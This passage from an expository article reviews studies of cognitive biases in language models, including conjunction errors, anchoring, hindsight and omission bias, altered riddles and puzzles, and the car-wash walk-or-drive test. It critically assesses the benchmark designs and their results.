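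A larger follow-up suggests that the models err mainly because they skip the calculation. Four models without reasoning had an average error of 5.1 points when they answered such problems directly, and 0.8 points when Jhang asked them to do the arithmetic first.

### Conjunctions and other rules of probability

Jhang cites a comparison in which GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8 percent of judgments and people in 58.5 percent. The figures match the original study, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), but its test was very different from the Linda problem.

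The human answers came from 553 Americans who judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states. It would be an error to rate Biden more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio. Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 the same questions once for each participant, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state. They told it to answer intuitively and showed it only its seven most recent answers, as a rough imitation of human memory.

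People's violations were also more severe. In 37 percent of them, the person rated the combination as more likely than both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. GPT-5's violation rate was even lower, at 12.9 percent, for questions about the 2028 election, so knowledge of the real result does not explain its advantage.

Imannezhad and colleagues argue that imitating human conditions should, if anything, have encouraged human-like errors. That seems right, but GPT-5 ran at its default level of reasoning, and an instruction to answer intuitively does not switch reasoning off, so the result is weak evidence about fast answering. The questions also contained no misleading description. Because an excess of a single point counted as a violation, some of the human "fallacies" may only reflect imprecise use of a slider.

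Jhang ran a test much closer to the Linda problem. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and lists every bird species he sees. Each model estimated the probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and, in a separate conversation, the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Across 20 such sketches, Qwen3-8B rated the combination 13 points higher on average than the single statement, and gpt-oss-120b rated it almost 10 points higher. The newer models showed an average difference close to zero or correctly rated the combination lower on average.

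When the models rated all the statements in one response, the average error disappeared in all six configurations. Putting the statements side by side makes the rule visible, but it also lets the model adjust one number to fit another. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Software that sends a model one question at a time does not let it compare the statements in this way.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found in *OptimismBench* that a model can obey the conjunction rule and still be incoherent in other ways. Five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral violated the rule in 0 to 10 percent of cases in English. When evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker over four steps, the same models' estimates should have moved steadily in one direction, but 28 to 33 percent of the changes went the wrong way. In other languages the figure reached 47 percent. Random variation may account for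 some of the reversals, since the researchers left sampling on.

They also asked 16 models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models the total was too high, by 4 to 17 points on average. It was too low by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a high total as optimism and a low one as pessimism, but their formula cannot support this:

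score = success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100

Swapping the two estimates leaves the score unchanged. A model that puts success at 80 and failure at 30 scores +10, and so does a model with the more pessimistic estimates of 30 for success and 80 for failure. The benchmark does show that the models' estimates are inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates, for example, averaged about 57 percent for success and about 56 percent for failure.

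In the election study, by contrast, GPT-5's estimates for Biden and Trump in a given state nearly always added up to 100, while the sums of people's estimates were off by about 25 points. The study designs probably explain much of the contrast with *OptimismBench*. The election study began with six questions about single states, and GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, so it could make each pair add up to 100. In *OptimismBench*, the model had no earlier answer to match. It also had to give its number before its one- or two-sentence explanation, which is close to fast answering for any model that does not reason internally first.

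### Anchoring

Studies disagree on whether more capable models are less prone to anchoring. In the research that Jhang reviews, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors, and Takenami and colleagues (2025) found the same for reasoning models negotiating prices. However, Lou and Sun (2026) found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

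These studies measure different things, depending on whether the anchor is relevant to the estimate. A number from a wheel of fortune is irrelevant, but a seller's opening offer is evidence about the price the seller would accept, so a negotiator who moves towards it may be reasoning well. *AnchorBench*, a benchmark built by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), therefore separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

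Jhang made the separation as clean as possible by using identical numbers in both roles. Each of 50 factual questions came with an anchor one and a half times the true value or the true value divided by one and a half. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

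index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

Here "high estimate" means the estimate given after the high anchor. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. For comparison, the wheel-of-fortune experiment on African countries in the United Nations gives about 0.31 by this formula.

With random anchors, the index was between −0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the same numbers came from a "reliable" source, it rose to 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Sonnet 5.5. At least these two models weighted a number by its source, as a sensible person would. An experiment that used only anchors from a "reliable" source would have shown strong anchoring in both.

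But the near-zero results overstate the models' resistance to anchoring. In a preliminary check, the four commercial configurations gave the correct answer 70 to 85 percent of the time without any anchor. A random number should not shift an answer that is already known, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants were guessing. Qwen3-8B, which gave the correct answer only 15 percent of the time, had an index of 0.95 with random anchors, but the uncertainty was so large that the true value could be zero or more than 2. It is still unknown how strongly a late-2026 model anchors when it cannot supply the answer from memory.

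### Framing and hindsight

The disease problem has no single correct choice, so Jhang tested framing with a calculation instead. A population is 60 percent group A and 40 percent group B. One version gives each group's success rate, the other gives each group's failure rate, and both ask for the overall chance of success. If the success rates are 50 and 40 percent, the answer in both versions is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 percent.

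When four non-reasoning models answered directly, their results differed by an average of 9.2 points between the two versions. The gap vanished when they did the arithmetic first. But the failure version needs an extra subtraction, and a model that skips it will seem to be swayed by the wording. The test is therefore better evidence about careless calculation than about the kind of framing that shifted physicians towards surgery.

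Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. Jhang described 90 everyday situations to models and asked how likely a given result was. In other runs, Jhang gave the model the result, told it to set that aside, and asked what it would have predicted. A human-like bias would make the second estimate higher. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini settings, it was 2 to 4 points lower, as if the models had overcorrected.

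Some models' estimates changed greatly when the prompt left out the instruction to set the result aside. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were then about 46 points above its foresight estimates, while Sonnet 5.5's were less than 1 point above. It seems more likely that GPT-6.1 Sol treated the question as being about something that had already happened, for which a high probability is correct, though the gap could also be extreme hindsight bias.

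### Asking for several estimates at once

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one later and averaging the two, an effect psychologists call the crowd within. Jhang's study mainly tested whether something similar works for models. The model gave five estimates in a single response, with a weight for each, and software calculated the weighted average.

Asking for five estimates instead of one did not reliably reduce errors. Jhang preregistered 21 comparisons between the two formats, covering hindsight, conjunctions, anchoring, defaults and related judgments. Five confirmed a difference. Three of these were improvements, such as a drop of about 4 points in one of Sonnet 5.5's errors, and two were increases in error. The largest effect by far was harmful. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, the model's average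 error rose from 7 points with one estimate to 18 with five. On the base-rate problems, the five-estimate format added about 1 point of error to Sonnet 5.5's nearly perfect answers.

A follow-up with four models that ran without reasoning compared several ways of asking:

| Request | Average error on base-rate problems (points) | Gap between framings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 9.2 |
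| Arithmetic first | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 4.0 |

Using several estimates narrowed the gap between framings. The weighted version also reduced the average error on the framing problems by almost 6 points, though most of that reduction came from one model, Gemma 4. Both versions made answers worse on the base-rate problems, and plain arithmetic did better than either version on both tasks.

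Asking for weights raised the errors by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang recalculated the weighted responses with equal weights, the errors changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the increase came from the request itself rather than the averaging. It is unknown why the request had this effect.

Averaging a model's five estimates is unlikely to help much anyway. Like the majority vote on Colombian law, an average cannot remove an error that all the estimates share. The model also generates the estimates in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so they are hardly independent.

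### Belief bias and omission bias

Someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the logic the same and makes the flaw obvious. A person with belief bias accepts the first version and rejects the second.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models arguments of this type, simpler inferences, and a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Some of the material agreed with common knowledge, some contradicted it, and some used nonsense words. Models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logical answer. This is one of the closest matches between human and machine errors, but the models date from 2023 or earlier,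 and the result may not hold for later reasoning models.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how American participants and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did.

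Most of the models also tended to answer "no", unlike the participants. Such a model might advise against reporting a colleague's misconduct, then also advise against staying silent when the question is reversed. This advice is inconsistent because it changes with the wording. A preference for inaction is hard to call an error in itself, since moral dilemmas seldom have an agreed right answer.

Status quo bias, a related human habit, is a preference for whatever is already in place. The results for language models conflict here too. According to Jhang's review, Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models and found that on average they preferred change, while Horton and colleagues (2023) found a preference for the status quo. Jhang asked models which of two options would be better for someone else, and stated that chance had decided which one was the current arrangement or the default.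 Labeling an option this way moved the average estimate by less than 2 points in every configuration, while a recommendation from an informed adviser moved it by 50 to 72 points.

Unlike Cheung and colleagues, Jhang asked for a probability, and neither option involved harm. A model could pass this test and still favour inaction in a moral dilemma.

### Which biases faded, persisted and grew

The errors that have declined most clearly are those that a short calculation prevents. Leading models now rarely give the tempting wrong answers to reflection problems, neglect base rates that a question states plainly, or rate a combination as more likely than its parts. The improvement is less reliable in small models and in models that must answer immediately, which can still make base-rate errors of 20 points or more.

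Inconsistency between answers to separate questions has persisted in much newer models. No single calculation prevents it, because each answer can look reasonable until someone compares them. This matters for software that queries a model thousands of times without ever showing it two related cases together. Anchoring can be grouped with these persistent errors only tentatively, because the latest test mostly used questions that the best models could already answer.

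Omission bias is the best candidate for a bias that grew, but only in the sense that it was stronger in models than in people. Cheung and colleagues did not show that it increased from one generation of models to the next. Models in 2022 also gave lure answers more often than people did, and those answers had nearly disappeared a year later.

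## Mistaking an altered problem for a familiar one

Language models sometimes answer a well-known question when asked a slightly different one. The answer to the old riddle "Feed me I live, give me water I die. What am I?" is fire. If "die" is changed to "thrive", the answer is a plant, and a model that still answers "fire" has recognised the riddle but missed the change.

In these cases, the tempting wrong answer is the right answer to another question. Ten cents tempts people who have never seen the bat-and-ball problem, whereas "fire" mainly tempts a solver that already knows the original riddle. Researchers test for this error with matched pairs of questions, which differ in one fact that changes the correct answer.

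### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described a similar error in people. He called it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting, and it occurs when a practised method blocks a simpler one. His participants had to measure out a given amount of water with three unmarked jars. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of whether mindfulness makes people less rigid, used problems of three types:

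| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | B − A − 2C |
| 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | B − A − 2C, or simply A + C |
| 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | A − C, but not B − A − 2C |

People first practise on problems like the one in the top row. Many then keep using the long method on problems like the one in the middle row, although adding two jars is enough. For the problem in the bottom row, the long method gives the wrong answer, 9.

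In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave different amounts of practice to 81 students who had not heard of the task.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two problems where either worked | Solved the problem that needs the short method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
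| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

These results suggest that practice beyond the first problem does make a difference, contrary to what Luchins had said, though each group had only about 14 students. Practice made students faster at using the method but worse at noticing when it no longer applied. The 40-problem group took 18 seconds on its last practice problem, compared with 32 seconds for the students who had only one.

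Pressure seems to strengthen the effect. In one of Luchins's experiments with schoolchildren, 58 percent failed the problem that needs the short method under ordinary conditions, and 97 percent failed when he told them the test was timed and would count towards their grades. Some of the children were close to tears, so distress may have contributed as well as haste.

### Riddles without the trick

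Language models learn from training data in which famous riddles often appear with their answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

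The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the responses used extended reasoning, so the results describe fast answering. The same models might do much better if they worked through the question first.

The models averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. The researchers also tested 100 people, who each answered six of the questions on paper with no time limit. The participants did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5 percent on them and 50.5 percent on the real ones.

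| Solver | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
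| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the real riddles, lost 63 and came last on the altered ones, well behind the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Looking for a trick or a hidden meaning accounted for 90.8 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles. People's errors on the real riddles were more mixed, and 57.6 percent came from taking the question literally. The models scored low even though unintended answers counted as correct if they were logically valid. For example, a model could answer that the horse was named Sunday, as long as the cowboy left on a Monday.

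To test whether the models made these errors because they had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle, asked it to continue word for word, and scored how closely the continuation matched the original. A riddle that a model can complete this way was very probably in its training data. All nine models could complete one about an echo, but there were others that no model could complete.

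Models that recalled a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. When recall was higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. For a model with an even chance on both, that would mean a rise to about 59 percent on the original and a fall to about 43 percent on the altered version. This is a correlation, because nobody controlled which riddles the models had memorised, but the Einstellung effect would produce the same pattern.

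The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers discarded eight human answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite. Most participants probably had no memorised answer to interfere with their reasoning. Crooks and McNeil's students, who practised the unsuitable method first, often made the same sort of mistake as the models. People who know these 30 riddles by heart might also get the altered versions wrong, but the riddle study did not test this.

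### Logic puzzles with the difficulty removed

Models make the same error on logic puzzles, which, unlike riddles, mostly don't prompt the solver to look for a trick.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. One classic puts an ant on each corner of a triangle and has every ant choose a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, which covers two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants pick the clockwise direction, so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. One model's response explicitly interpreted "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction".

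The leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7 percent, and GPT-4o scored 29.5 percent. Some answers marked wrong may be defensible, because the markers compared each response with a single expected answer. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The expected explanation was that the dog is bald, and the markers had to reject any other, however plausible. The researchers did reword puzzles when they noticed an ambiguity.

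Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, went further. They edited 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

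The chameleons in the original puzzle can't all become maroon. Each meeting lowers two of the color counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to be maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if they start out differing by a multiple of three. No two of the starting counts, 13, 15 and 17, differ by a multiple of three. The unpuzzle changes the 13 to 15, which makes the purple and yellow counts equal. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

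All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the "unpuzzles", the easy versions, than on the original puzzles. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3 percent to 19.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8 to 62.9, and o3's from 87.6 to 74.2.

The most informative part of the study is a second rewrite. For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers kept the logic and changed the setting. The chameleons became football fans: 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on these than on the unpuzzles with the familiar wording, by 5 to 19 points. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 percent. The models could therefore do some of the reasoning that they had failed to do when the puzzle looked familiar. They still got plenty of the reworded questions wrong, so recall accounts for only part of the trouble. (Two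 of the tested models also wrote first drafts of the new versions, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow.)

The model sometimes answered correctly without recognizing that the problem had changed. On the chameleon unpuzzle, OpenAI's o1 reused the original puzzle's argument about multiples of three, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered "yes". It did not mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off. Human readers found that 38 of o1's 97 solutions wrongly carried over material from the original puzzles, and six of those 38 still reached the right answer.

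### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to win a car by picking one of three doors. One door hides the car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant didn't pick to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) proves that always switching wins two times in three if the first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right, because switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong.

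The answer to the Monty Hall problem depends heavily on how the host behaves. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) analyzes a variant in which the host slips and accidentally opens a door that happens to have no car behind it. The two closed doors are then equally likely to hide the car, so switching does not improve the contestant's chances.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is a mistake. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both remaining doors do. The sheep revealed is the ordinary one.

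How likely the host was to reveal that sheep depends on what the contestant's own door hides:

- If it hides the valuable sheep, the host had only the ordinary one to show, so the probability is 1.
- If it hides the car, the host could have shown either sheep, so the probability is 1/2.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it, so the probability is 0.

All three cases were equally likely at the start, which gives:

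chance that the first door hides the valuable sheep = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 0) = 2/3

The contestant should stay put. Several models recommended switching, which is the famous answer.

The researchers gave this and 19 other counterintuitive problems to models from eight companies, with reasoning switched on and off. Average accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 96 percent on 50 textbook probability exercises. In a separate comparison, Avena and colleagues disguised some classic paradoxes by changing the story but keeping the mathematics, and accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average. Stronger models sometimes recognised the original problem anyway, so a perfect disguise might have lowered the scores further.

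Rewording lowered scores here but raised them in the study with the chameleons. Both results make sense if familiar wording prompts the model to recall an old answer. A new story would make that recall less likely, which would lower scores when the old answer is still correct and raise them when it has become wrong.

### Whether reasoning models do better

Reasoning models usually make this error less often, but they are still prone to it. Avena and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested each company's models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy on the counterintuitive problems, with the notable exception of Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84 percent. The configurations that did worst on the disguised paradoxes all had reasoning switched off.

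*Phantom Recall* compares different models from the same company, so the gaps between them reflect other improvements as well as reasoning. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not. Anthropic's two models were much closer. Claude Sonnet 4, tested as a reasoning model, solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, but failed 25 that the older model solved.

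The unpuzzle results are also mixed. The drop from puzzle to unpuzzle was smallest for o3, at 13 points. Three other reasoning models (o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) dropped by 27 to 31 points, about the same as the 29 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost without reasoning.

Extra reasoning can even create the error. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) uses a variant in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without reasoning answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci numbers. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Recitation over Reasoning* that changing one phrase in elementary-school problems could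 reduce the performance of top models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60 percent.

Models show the same weakness on medical questions. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions intended to trigger the Einstellung effect. One describes a patient on blood thinners, a common set-up for a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, and most of them missed the same 20 questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 50. Every model was prompted to work step by step, so this was not a test of fast answering. *MedEinst* (2026), which uses matched pairs of diagnostic cases, also found that leading models were very susceptible to such shortcuts despite high accuracy on ordinary cases.

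The newest models in any of these tests date from the first half of 2026, and error rates may have fallen since.

### What the failures say about memorisation

The evidence supports the claim that a model can give a recalled answer even when the wording of the question calls for a different one. Some of these researchers draw broader conclusions than the evidence supports. Malek and colleagues write that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning", and Avena and colleagues write that models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners.

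The nine models in the riddle study got about half of the altered questions right, whereas a model that could only repeat the original answers would fail nearly all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against the broad conclusion. It could recite as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still answered 86 percent of the altered versions correctly, so having an answer in memory does not force a model to use it. The football fans example is further evidence, since a model that solves the reworded unpuzzle but fails the familiar one evidently has some ability that it didn't use on the familiar one.

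When people fail an altered problem, nobody concludes that they lack the underlying ability. After 40 practice problems, more than half of Crooks and McNeil's students failed a problem that takes a single subtraction, though they could certainly subtract.

The evidence gives no more support to the opposite conclusion, that models read each question afresh and only occasionally slip. If the models had worked out the classic paradoxes from scratch, their accuracy would hardly have fallen on the disguised versions. o1's answer about the chameleons also shows that even a correct response can rest on a recalled solution.

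Some of the failures may also be guesses about what the person meant. A question that ends "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may simply have misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that looking for a trick is rational when nearly every riddle has one, and reply that the model still has not checked whether this particular question needs a trick. Their reply is fair for most of their riddles but less convincing for the ants in *Phantom Recall*, because "randomly pick the clockwise direction" reads like a slip, and a careful person might correct it too. It would be better to point out the odd wording and answer both versions, but a model that has to give one definitive answer can't.

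## Letting an obvious detail override an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon said that their car needed washing and asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Unlike the altered riddles and puzzles, this question has no famous original whose answer a model might be recalling. The tempting answer comes from the usually sound habit of walking to places that are close. The question states the distance but not the requirement that the car be at the car wash. In attribute substitution terms, the easy question "how far is it?" has replaced "what does washing the car require?"

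### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models: 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
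| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

A single run per model would have been misleading. In a first round of one run each, 11 models gave the correct answer, "drive", but six of them got it wrong at least once in the next ten runs. Perplexity's Sonar gave a strange reason for its correct answer in the first round, which was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time.

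Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 percent said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well. The comparison is loose because GPT-5's figure comes from one model whose answers varied between runs, while thousands of people each answered once.

Some of the people who chose "walk" were probably careless, and the survey had no control question to identify them. But if careless people choose at random, about half of them would choose "drive", so carelessness could explain all the wrong answers only if 57 percent of participants were guessing. More likely, the short distance misled some people too.

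That casts some doubt on benchmarks whose questions are supposedly trivial for people. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has five questions of the car-wash type, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged 40 percent on them, but Tang tested no people.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps. Tang reports that extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on these five questions by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. The benchmark's published totals imply three runs per question, or 15 answers per model, so GPT-5.4 gained two correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 lost one. In Wunderlich's test, Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, was right only twice.

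### How distance and the need for the car combine

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights and found that their answers depended on both the distance and whether the errand required the car. The models had therefore not completely replaced the real question with one about distance, but they did not treat the requirement as decisive either.

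They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In one set of prompts the user wanted a car wash, and in the other the user wanted coffee, for which walking makes sense if the shop is near. The researchers ended each prompt with a cue for the final answer and read off the probabilities of the two words. The models therefore answered fast, with no reasoning text. The score was:

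score = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. For coffee, the score fell as the distance grew, as it should. For the car wash it fell along a curve of much the same shape, only lower:

car wash score ≈ coffee score + shift

The shift is negative and roughly constant for a given model. Three of the models show how this produces right and wrong answers:

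| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away converts to odds of about 4,400 to 1. When the task required the car, the odds fell sharply to about 130 to 1, but still strongly favoured walking.

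GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving on every phrasing of the car wash question at 100 metres. Yet its shift toward driving was hardly bigger than that of GPT-OSS-20B, which failed on every phrasing. The larger model succeeded because it already had little preference for walking, even when the trip was for coffee, so a modest shift was enough. Anyone who tested the two models only on the car wash question would have concluded that the larger one understood the requirement much better.

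Li and colleagues emphasise how strongly the two curves correlate (0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. A similar shape also isn't an error in itself, since a model could grow more confident about driving as the distance increases and still be right throughout. That is roughly what happened when the researchers varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase home. The curves again had similar shapes, but four of six models chose correctly at every distance because the shift was big enough.

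Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that applied this requirement consistently would have no reason to switch. The substitution is therefore partial, because the requirement still counts but a short enough distance can outweigh it.

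### Scoring both versions of a question

GPT-OSS-120B's success points to a problem with the usual test for this error, which counts right answers to questions that contain a hidden requirement. A model that always answered "drive" would get full marks, but it would give the wrong answer for someone who only wants to buy a gift card at a car wash 50 metres away and could walk.

Li and colleagues therefore built 100 matched pairs. In the active version of each pair, an unstated requirement applies, and in the removed version, a small edit takes it away. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version without seeing the other. A pair could stay in the set only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed that action. The researchers fixed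 the pairs before showing them to any model, then gave each version to ten models seven times in July 2026.

Their main measure is selectivity, written S:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often the solver chooses the cautious action (driving, for example) in the active version, where it is right, and pR is how often it chooses the same action in the removed version, where it is unnecessary. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92 percent of the time when the requirement applied and 31 percent of the time when it didn't:

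S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

| Solver | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| A solver that is always cautious | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A one-sided test measures only the accuracy in the pA column, where the always-cautious solver ties for first place with Claude Opus 4.6. On selectivity, that solver ranks last and Opus ranks fourth of the ten models. GPT-5.4's average accuracy across both versions is (0.916 + 0.694) ÷ 2 = 0.805, so its one-sided score of 0.916 is about 11 points too high. A one-sided score is too high whenever a solver applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did.

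Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human figure is probably a little high because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs, which excluded those that divided people. The raters were also trained and paid by the hour, unlike people tapping one of two buttons in an online survey.

The pairs separate two weaknesses. The models chose the cautious action unnecessarily about equally often for every type of requirement. They missed real requirements mostly in cases like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. On those 16 pairs, the ten models chose correctly 73 percent of the time in the active version, compared with 92 percent or more for each of the other types, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47 percent of the time on those pairs but every time on the other types. On average, the models said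 "drive" 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car.

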